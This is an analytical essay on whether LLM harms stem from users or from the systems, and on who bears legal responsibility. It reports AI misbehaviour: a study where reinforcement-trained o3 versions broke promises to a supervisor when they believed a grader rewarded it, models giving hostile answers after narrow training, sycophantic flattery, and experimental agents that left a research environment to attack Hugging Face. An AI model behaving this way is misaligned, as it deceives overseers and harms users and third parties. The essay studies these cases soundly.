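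A defender of the user-risk claim could point out that even an agent system usually starts with someone's instruction, but this doesn't show that the danger depends only on that person. Two people who want the same thing could each tell a coding agent, in the same words, to free some space on a laptop. If one agent deleted temporary files and the other deleted the family photographs, the difference would come from the agents.

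A defect can make even a simple tool dangerous. If a ladder has a crack hidden under its paint, a careful person may climb it correctly and still fall. The ladder has no aims and does nothing by itself, but a sound ladder would have held. So even if LLMs are tools in the narrowest sense, it doesn't follow that the risks come from the users rather than the systems.

A person might still be to blame for building the ladder badly or failing to inspect it, but blaming the manufacturer is different from blaming the user. The remedy would also differ, because teaching people to climb carefully does not mend a cracked rung. Elavsky makes a similar point about cars, noting that seatbelts save lives whether or not the driver drives well.

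The conclusion also treats users and systems as alternatives, although a danger can depend on both, just as the area of a rectangle depends on both its width and its height.

### Whether technology is neutral

The claim that the risks come from users resembles a more general view that philosophers call the value-neutrality thesis. It holds that technology is neither good nor bad in itself and that only its uses can be. A knife can be used to kill an innocent person or to peel an orange for someone who is starving. *On Guns and other Devices* illustrates the view with the American gun lobby's slogan, "Guns don't kill people, people kill people." Philosophers seldom defend the thesis explicitly, and Heyndels names Joseph Pitt as the clear exception.

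In *“Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill”; Values in and/or Around Technologies*, Pitt (2014) holds that values belong to people. He challenges opponents to explain what it means, beyond a figure of speech, for an object to contain a value. Someone who takes a gun apart will find a barrel, a spring and a trigger, but no value. Heyndels describes the usual objection, which is that people design some technologies with moral values or immoral purposes in mind. Pitt's challenge applies to this objection too, because a designer's purpose is a fact about the designer.

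The political theorist Langdon Winner gave the most famous examples on the other side in his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* He wrote that the planner Robert Moses had built the bridges over the roads to the Long Island beaches too low for buses. If so, the bridges would have kept out poor and black New Yorkers, who relied on buses, long after Moses left office. Historians and sociologists have disputed the story, and Pitt cites a critique that counts it among the "urban legends" of the field.

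Winner argued that the design of the tomato harvester favoured large farms, whatever its buyers intended. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine, which picked tomatoes much more cheaply than people could but was so expensive that it paid only on large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Winner did not think that anyone had plotted against the small growers.

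Edge's *Technologies Have Biases* compares guns with pillows. People have killed with both, but guns are much more biased towards killing. We can test for this kind of bias by keeping the people and their intentions the same, changing the object, and seeing whether some outcome becomes more frequent. For example, if every angry person with a gun had a pillow instead, fewer people would die. This test doesn't require us to find a value inside the object.

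Pitt could accept all of this and still deny that guns contain values. That denial would not support the claim that the risks come from users, because something can be dangerous without having values. The same drivers have more accidents on an icy road than on a dry one, though neither road has values. LLMs could therefore all be neutral in Pitt's sense even if some are far more dangerous than others.

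The philosopher James Garvey thinks the word "tool" hides this possibility. In *Generative AI is not just a tool for learning*, Garvey (2026) argues that the metaphor suggests moral neutrality and places responsibility on the user, so people stop asking about the companies that design and market the systems. He also dislikes the opposite habit of saying that a chatbot has "gone rogue", because it distracts people from their own part in the result and from the companies' choices. One reader replied that generative AI is a tool and that students should learn to use it well. That is good advice, but it doesn't conflict with Garvey's argument, since training users and designing safer systems can both reduce harm.

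### Harm that users intend

The best evidence for the claim that the risks come from users is cases where people set out to do harm. On October 8, 2026, OpenAI reported in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had found two covert propaganda campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, whose operators used ChatGPT. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, notes that OpenAI rated them 4 and 5 out of 6 for severity and had never before reported a campaign it considered high-impact.

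The Russian operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. They ran a fake research centre and hired local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials.

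Most of the operation, however, did not depend on AI. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators seem to have used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and that AI-made fakes were a minority of the work. The operators could have carried out the episode with the widest reach by phone and letter. They said they had impersonated a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding events that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. After a Polish news report about one event, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's admirers from entering.

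The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets. They used ChatGPT to polish the articles and write to editors. They also used it to produce batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention. Darren Linvill, who studies online propaganda at Clemson University, told NPR that AI did more than save the group time. He said it helped them write text that legitimate outlets would publish, which he thinks a similar Iranian operation would have found much harder a few years earlier.

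In both campaigns, people chose the aim and the targets, as the user-risk claim predicts. But the Iranian case shows why the system matters. With a worse language model, the operators would have had the same intentions, but fewer editors would probably have accepted their articles. Nobody can say how many fewer, because there was no similar group working without AI to compare them with. The evidence also covers only operators whom OpenAI caught. Part of it comes from the operators' own reports to their superiors, in which they sometimes took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

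A randomised trial can provide the missing comparison. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading LLMs, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The companies' safety filters were switched off, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

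Four people in the LLM group (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). If LLMs made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the LLM group about 76% of the time. The LLM group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

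The trial doesn't rule out that LLMs helped. Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the LLM group than of the internet group completed the step. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that LLMs made success less likely. So few people finished that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the central tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the LLM group to succeed.

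These results are evidence against the idea that anyone with bad intentions and a chatbot could make a biological weapon in the summer of 2025. They are much weaker evidence about late 2026, because the models have improved a great deal since then. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst case. An expert might also get more out of the same LLM than a novice, who often cannot tell when an answer is wrong.

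The trial's design is as relevant as its results to the claim that the risks come from users. The two groups contained similar people with similar instructions, so any difference between them would have come from the LLMs. If somebody repeats the trial with current models and the LLM group does far better, the users' intentions will not explain the change.

Intended harm requires different safeguards from accidents. Many companies have a person approve an agent's actions before it carries them out. Happe and colleagues observe that this helps well-meaning users prevent mistakes but does not stop an attacker, who will approve the attack.

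### Harm that nobody asked for

The claim that the risks come from users is weakest when a system harms people who use it in ordinary ways. One case began on April 24, 2025, when OpenAI started to release an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began to restore the previous version the next day.

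OpenAI had not intended to make its model flatter users. Its developers had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward in reinforcement learning based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a response. This reward favoured agreement, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

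OpenAI's tests before the release did not reveal the problem. The model did well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured flattery. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. This focus would be reasonable if the user-risk claim were true, but it left OpenAI poorly prepared to detect a model that misbehaved with everyone.

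Defenders of the claim could say that users caused the problem by rewarding flattery with their clicks, but someone who asked for advice about a quarrel on April 26 had no control over millions of other people's clicks. They could have asked the same question a week earlier and got a more balanced answer. The update changed the model while the users and their intentions stayed the same. We do not know how much harm the updated model did in those few days, because OpenAI gave no estimate.

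The episode is also a poor example of an AI agent with its own plan, because the simplest explanation is that training made agreeable answers more likely. Like the cracked ladder, a system can therefore be dangerous without being an agent.

**Narrow training with broad effects.** Training can also change a model's behaviour in areas unrelated to the training data. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported training GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security holes without warning them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave none. The broad effect disappeared when the researchers kept the same code but changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

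Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, find that it is broad but affects some questions much more than others. They could use a model's internal states before the narrow training to partly predict how well it would do on particular questions afterwards. So the result depends on what was already in the network as well as on the new examples.

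The experiment is limited as evidence of everyday danger because Betley and colleagues deliberately trained the model on bad examples and selected the questions, and the model only produced text. Someone who trains a model to write insecure code has not asked for hostile answers to other questions and has no reason to expect them, even if, as a defender of the user-risk claim might argue, the training itself is misuse. A company that adapts a model for a narrow purpose could also train it on bad examples without noticing.

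**Reward seeking.** Flattery and hostile answers could both be mere habits. A more worrying possibility is that reinforcement learning teaches a model to work out what will earn reward and do that, even when its users and developers want something else. This is difficult to detect. As long as the grader, the program that scores the model's answers, rewards proper work, a model that aims for reward behaves just like one that aims to do the job properly.

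Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed about the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one reinforcement learning run, made two copies of each, and trained the copies further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. The documents described what the grader and the leadership preferred but not how AI models behave, so the copies could not simply imitate an example.

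In the main test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a programming task. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
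| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

By the late stage, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. It followed the grader's preferences even though the documents implied that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The model acted differently when it believed its actions would have different results, which is the kind of evidence needed to meet Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent. A fixed habit of breaking or keeping promises would have produced similar figures in both columns.

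Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences, such as whether to put single or double quotation marks around text in a program. Over 14 tests, later versions increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, the results changed comparatively little during training. The researchers had first checked their method on models they had trained to favour a known party, and it usually identified that party.

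The effect grew clearly in two of the four main programming tests, while the evidence from the other two was mixed. The versions of o3 also had no safety training, unlike the model that OpenAI released, and had learned their beliefs from an unusual procedure. Both early copies broke their promises much less often than the early version had before reading any documents, so the documents seem to have made honesty more prominent in general. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can produce this tendency, but not how common it is in the products people use.

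If models often give more weight to an imagined grader than to the user, the claim that the risks come from users is considerably weaker. Someone who asks for a working program has not asked the model to break a promise, and wording the request more carefully may not help. Good behaviour in tests would also be less reassuring, since a model might behave well only where it predicts that good behaviour will be rewarded.

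### Harms of competition and mass use

Some harms arise even though every user means well and the system works as its developers intended. Suppose 200 people apply for a job and the employer will interview ten of them, so each has a 5% chance on average. One applicant uses an LLM to write a much better letter and raises her chance to 10%. The others notice and do the same, which brings everyone's chance back to 5%, and the employer can learn little from the 200 polished letters about who would be good at the job. No applicant could have avoided this by using the LLM more responsibly, and anyone who stopped using it while the others continued would only have hurt their own chances.

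The philosopher David Morrow has used collective action problems like this one, in which each person does what is best for them and the group ends up worse off, to argue against value neutrality. According to a post on the website of the IEET, a think tank for the ethics of new technologies, he argues that a technology can make such problems more likely by changing how easy various options are. Before LLMs, good letters took hours to write, and employers could learn something about applicants from that effort. LLMs removed the effort, so their design contributed to the result even though they did not malfunction.

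AI developers can get into the same position. If one company spends two more months on testing, its customers may move to a rival that does not. Both companies might prefer that everyone tested for longer, yet still release their own models early.

Mass use can also turn a small fault into a large harm. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the flattery episode, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that a single default personality could not suit them all. If a chat assistant with that many weekly users gave one in 100,000 of them bad advice that they acted on, 5,000 people would be affected every week. A human adviser with the same error rate and 20 clients a week would make such a mistake about once in 96 years.

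Human advisers also make different mistakes from one another, so someone who asks two of them has a good chance of noticing when one is wrong. But two people who ask the same LLM may get the same wrong answer and take their agreement as confirmation. The narrow range of opinions that Flechtner found in discussions among LLM agents might affect public debate similarly, although no single conversation would show any harm.

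Elavsky's example of the car shows how large such effects can become. He complains that since the car was invented, American cities have become places where people can hardly walk. Drivers did not intend this, and how well they drove does not explain it. The design of the car does not explain it by itself either, because people also made many decisions about roads, parking and where to build houses.

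### Why the causes do not divide into shares

There is evidence that the risks come from both users and systems, but there may be no way to say what share comes from each. An invented example shows why. Suppose there are two language models, A and B, and that 1% of all chats are with malicious users. The table gives the number of harmful incidents per million chats.

| | Ordinary users | Malicious users | All users together |
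|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 40 | 1.39 |
| Model B | 5 | 200 | 6.95 |

The last column is an average weighted by how common each kind of user is. For model A it is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 40 = 1.39, and for model B it is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 200 = 6.95.

With either model, a chat with a malicious user is 40 times as likely to end in harm as one with an ordinary user, so the user-risk claim is right that users matter a great deal. But model B is five times as dangerous as model A for ordinary users, for malicious users and for both groups combined. The claim that the danger does not depend on the system is therefore false in this example.

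The effects of the user and the model multiply. Suppose the rate is 1 for an ordinary user with model A, a malicious user multiplies it by 40, and model B multiplies it by 5. The rate for a malicious user with model B is then 200, an increase of 199. The model's share of that increase depends on which we change first. If we change the user first, the rate rises from 1 to 40, and changing the model then adds another 160, so the model seems responsible for about 80% of the increase. If we change the model first, the rate rises only from 1 to 5, so the model seems responsible for about 2%. Nothing in the example makes one order more correct than the other.

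We can still compare how much each measure would help. With model B, malicious chats account for 2 of the 6.95 incidents, so blocking every malicious user and keeping model B would prevent about 29% of incidents. Replacing model B with model A and blocking nobody would prevent 80%. The comparison depends on the numbers. If 10% of chats were with malicious users, blocking all of them would prevent about 82% of incidents, slightly more than changing the model. In practice, no company can identify every malicious user, and a safer model may cost more or be less useful.

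Counting incidents also treats them as equally bad. If the harms to ordinary users were mostly poor advice and those from malicious users included attacks on hospitals, a company might reasonably prioritize the malicious 1%. The causes also may not simply multiply, since training a model to refuse requests for help with fraud might reduce the harm from malicious users without changing the rate for ordinary users.

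The number of malicious users may depend on the system. Happe and colleagues argue that LLM-based agents have sharply reduced the skill needed to attack computers, so more people can now attempt it. Suppose model B makes attacks so much easier that malicious users account for 2% of its chats instead of 1%. Its overall rate then rises to 0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × 200 = 8.9 incidents per million, more than six times the rate for model A. Someone surveying the incidents would find more of them in chats with malicious users and might blame the users for the increase, although many of them would not have attempted an attack without model B.

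## Who is responsible when a system causes harm

Causing harm is different from having to answer for it. A driver who faints at the wheel without warning may cause a crash without being to blame. An employer usually has to pay for an accident its courier causes at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Responsibility can mean deserving blame, owing compensation, or having a duty to explain what happened and stop it from happening again. Different people may have these responsibilities for the same accident. Evidence about whether a harm depended on the user or the system therefore helps determine who should answer for it, but is not enough on its own.

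### What "tool" and "agent" imply

Garvey distrusts the word "tool" because it seems to put responsibility on the user. The Substack post *LLMs Are Tools*, by understoryai, insists on the word, arguing that if people saw LLMs as tools, they would blame the companies that make them. It also accuses OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of presenting AI as more than a tool in order to avoid responsibility, but gives no evidence about his motives.

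The post is right that makers are often responsible for harm their tools cause. In many countries, a manufacturer is strictly liable for defective products. An injured person has to prove that a defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If a ladder breaks because of a hidden crack, its maker may have to pay even if it inspected every rung. Calling an LLM a tool therefore doesn't settle whether the user misused it or the maker sold a defective product.

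Calling an LLM an agent doesn't excuse its maker. A sheepdog chooses its own movements, but in many places its owner has to pay if it bites someone. If Keshet is right that LLMs cannot be morally responsible, then either people are to blame for what an LLM-based agent does or nobody is.

The words "tool" and "agent" do affect how people organise their work. *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Flechais, 2026) reports interviews with 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies. The interviewees were mostly comfortable with an LLM they regarded as a tool, because a person reviewed its output and answered for the result. They hesitated over an LLM that worked more like a teammate. One said that "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore". Some teams gave up on using an LLM because they could not settle who was responsible, even though they expected it to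 improve their work. Their caution makes sense, but people were answerable for the tool's output because they reviewed it, so a company gains nothing by calling its agent a tool if it lets the agent run unchecked.

### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) makes the best-known argument that nobody may be responsible. It starts from the principle that people are justly responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to act differently. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do. Even a candle has an unwritten manual, so someone who burns down their house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

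A machine that learns during use does not fit this arrangement. In one of the paper's examples, a lift adapts to the traffic in an office tower by trial and error, and an executive misses an important meeting after it leaves her waiting for half an hour. The people in the building did not choose the lift's behaviour. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since the sale, so nobody could have predicted the delay. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold either responsible, and that society cannot realistically give up such machines.

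A deployed LLM's weights are fixed, unlike the lift's settings, but its developers still cannot predict how it will respond to every new text.

The argument's weakest step is the inference that someone who cannot predict a particular error has no control over the harm. Suppose a coding agent carries out 100,000 tasks a month and destroys somebody's data in one out of every 10,000. Nobody knows which tasks will go wrong, but the company that sells the agent can expect about ten losses a month, which would cost $50,000 in total if each cost $5,000 to put right. A confirmation step that prevented nine out of ten losses would save $45,000 a month and cost $6,000. American courts sometimes judge carelessness by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent. By that test, a company that left out this step would be careless, even though it could not have foreseen any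 particular loss.

Matthias considers such statistics in a footnote and rejects them because they do not guarantee that the machine will make no errors. But we hold people responsible for taking risks even when they could not have guaranteed safety. A driver who speeds past a school is to blame for hitting a child even though most such journeys end safely. In another footnote, Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without an adequate warning, but adds that a safer kind may not have been available. The same reasoning could make LLM developers responsible in many cases, because besides warning users, they can delay a release, restrict what the model may do or decline to sell it for dangerous work.

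The philosopher Deborah Johnson replied in 2015 that a responsibility gap is not an inevitable result of the technology. People decide whether to build machines that nobody can answer for, and they can assign duties before anything goes wrong, for example by requiring a named supervisor. That requirement works only if the supervisor has enough time, information and authority to prevent harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system but has little control over it. Supervision can also defeat the purpose of a machine. Matthias describes a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no specialist to check its diagnoses.

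Another solution is to separate blame from compensation. Strict liability or compulsory insurance can pay victims without establishing who was at fault. This doesn't help someone who wants to know whom to blame, but blame may not always be appropriate. John Danaher, a legal scholar at the University of Galway, has argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome because being held responsible for a choice between terrible options makes people suffer. This is a humane argument for not blaming a doctor who has one ventilator and two patients, but it gives no reason to excuse a company that could have tested its product for another month.

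These replies leave a smaller gap than Matthias described. If the developer, the company selling the agent and the user all took reasonable care, and nobody could have expected that kind of harm, perhaps nobody deserves blame, though someone still has to bear the loss.

### Blaming the user in court

The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, includes strict product liability claims for defective design and failure to warn. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they called his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" and said OpenAI's monitoring system had flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide in his messages to ChatGPT.

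Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI responded in November 2025 by denying that ChatGPT had caused Adam Raine's death. The company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* quotes OpenAI's further argument that the causes may have included his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT.

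The word "unforeseeable" matters because American product law generally excuses a maker only from misuse that it could not reasonably have expected. Chair makers know that people stand on chairs to change light bulbs, so a chair that collapses under someone doing this may be defective, whatever its label says. Similarly, a company's rule against discussing suicide with a chatbot does not make such conversations unforeseeable. If OpenAI had a system that flagged them, it evidently expected some. Foreseeable misuse can still reduce the compensation, and the Raines have to prove that the design was defective and contributed to their son's death.

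OpenAI makes a different argument in a case where the user harmed other people. A woman has sued the company in a Florida federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's response that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. The strength of this argument depends on what he wrote to ChatGPT. A company may know that a few of its millions of users will commit violent crimes without knowing which ones, but it has much more reason to suspect a user who describes a plan.

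Product liability applies to a chatbot only if it is a product, and companies have disputed that it is. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app in which people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of the case. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations.

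This distinction is easier to apply to an age check than to an LLM's behaviour. If training makes a chatbot encourage a user's despair, the harm comes through words, but the tendency to write them is part of the design. The ruling was also a preliminary decision by one trial judge. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

### Suits by state governments

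On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main accusation is that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The alleged harms include encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting or failing to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

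A claim about false advertising does not depend on whether ChatGPT is a tool or an agent. A company that lies about the safety of its products has deceived its customers whether it sells ladders or guard dogs. Florida had already sued in June, and its suit also made the more direct claims. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* lists strict liability for a defective design and for failure to warn among the suit's ten counts.

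The October suits also mention agents that commit computer crimes or deceive people against the user's intention, and Iowa added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. These claims concern events like those of July 2026, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models, which should have stayed inside OpenAI's research environment, attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack lasted more than two days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

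California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on November 16. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the public, and of breaking the state's law on unfair business practices. No outside user can be blamed, because OpenAI was running the tests itself. Bonta rejects the claim that the models went rogue and alleges that the attack was entirely foreseeable, since OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit seems to single it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. But if every major laboratory had identified the problem, it is harder to call it unforeseeable. A court has yet to decide whether OpenAI's precautions were inadequate.

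### The defence that the AI acted by itself

In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-price flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. This was wrong, and the airline refused the discount. It argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02.

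California lawmakers used this case when they considered AB 316, which has applied since January 1, 2026. Under the law, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A legislative analysis by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *AB 316* (2025), found no example of such a defence succeeding, so the law was a precaution.

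Business groups feared that AB 316 would also stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The final text, printed in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), expressly lets defendants dispute what caused the harm, argue that it was unforeseeable, or show that someone else was at fault. The company that made the lift in Matthias's example could no longer avoid liability just by saying that the lift had decided for itself, but it could still argue that no reasonable company would have expected the delay.

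### Europe's new rules and a draft American law

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further for some kinds of harm. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and it expressly covers software, including AI systems, though not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. To decide this, courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product and whether it can keep learning after the sale.

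Under the directive, a court can also presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove and the injured person shows that it was likely. The company can then try to disprove it. Software makers also remain liable for defects caused by their own later updates. But a company can generally escape liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, so part of the responsibility gap may remain.

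The SAFE AI Act, a US discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It has one Republican backer. Such a rule would give developers a strong reason to look for dangerous behaviour that no user asked for. Depending on its details, it might also make them pay for harm that a careless customer could easily have prevented.

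### Legal personhood

Some people would address the gap in responsibility by making the AI system itself liable. This need not mean that the system is conscious or deserves rights, since companies are legal persons too. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider creating a status of "electronic persons" that would make the most sophisticated autonomous robots responsible for repairing the damage they caused. The Commission did not propose such a status.

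On October 30, 2026, Pope Leo XIV told a group of AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News (*Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*). He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight.

His worry has a practical basis. A company can pay compensation because it has money, and its directors have reasons to avoid losing it. Suppose a developer gave an AI system legal personhood and a bank account with $1,000, and the system then caused $20,000 of damage. If only the system were liable, the victim would lose $19,000 while the developer kept its profits. The state could require the system to carry insurance, but it could require the same of the developer without creating a new legal person. Personhood might become more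 useful if AI systems could own property and respond to penalties. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, imagines people treating an AI agent first as an object, then as a minor, and only later as a responsible individual. Parents and guardians have duties while a child is growing up, so even this comparison does not excuse the makers of present systems.

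### A coding agent that deletes a customer's photographs

With an LLM-based agent, Happe and colleagues point out, responsibility is spread over several parties. Suppose a developer trains an LLM and a second company, the deployer, builds a coding agent on it. A small photo-storage firm is the user. It asks the agent to free some disk space, and the agent permanently deletes a customer's photographs. Each party had a different chance to prevent this:

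| Party | What it can best control | Reasonable duties |
|---|---|---|
| User | The instruction, the stored data and the agent's access to them | Keep backups, limit the agent's access and follow warnings |
| Deployer | The software that carries out the model's commands | Require confirmation before permanent deletion and test the agent on realistic tasks |
| Developer | The model's training and general tendencies | Test for destructive behaviour, reduce it and tell deployers what remains |

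Burgess argues that responsibility lies mainly with whoever can still refuse what they receive. The LLM only returns text, so the deployer is responsible for the software that turns that text into a deletion, and the storage firm is responsible for using the agent. This argument is a good reason to expect the deployer to add a confirmation step. It is less fair to the storage firm, which can refuse to use the agent but cannot inspect the model's training. Product liability shifts responsibility back to makers partly because they usually know more about their products than buyers do.

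Any of the three could bear most of the fault, depending on the facts. The storage firm is mainly to blame if it ignored a clear warning and gave the agent access to the only copy of the photographs. The deployer is mainly to blame if it promised that the agent would always ask before deleting anything, and a bug caused the agent not to ask. If the developer's tests had shown that the model deletes people's files when a disk is full, and the developer told nobody, then much of the blame falls on the developer.

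Often more than one party will have been careless. A court can compare how far each fell short of its duties, even if there is no correct way to divide the cause of the loss between the user and the system. Suppose recovering the photographs costs €10,000, and a court assigns 20% of the fault to the storage firm, 50% to the deployer and 30% to the developer. If the deployer is bankrupt, the customer loses its €5,000 share, unless the law lets her collect the full amount from either of the others. The European directive allows this when two or more companies are liable under it for the same damage.

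The directive covers the destruction of data only if the data is not used for professional purposes, so it would help this customer but not a wedding photographer who lost commercial pictures in the same deletion. The photographer would have to rely on the contract with the storage firm or prove that somebody was careless. The storage firm may have accepted terms that limit what it can recover from the deployer, but the customer never agreed to those terms.

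In California, AB 316 would prevent all three parties from arguing that the agent acted autonomously, though each could still blame the others. The hardest case is where the firm kept backups, the deployer required confirmation, the developer tested thoroughly, and the agent still destroyed every copy through a flaw that nobody could have found. It might then be unfair to blame any of them, but there is good reason not to make the customer bear the loss. They could have insured against it, and they all chose to make, sell or use the agent and hoped to profit from it, while she only stored her photographs.
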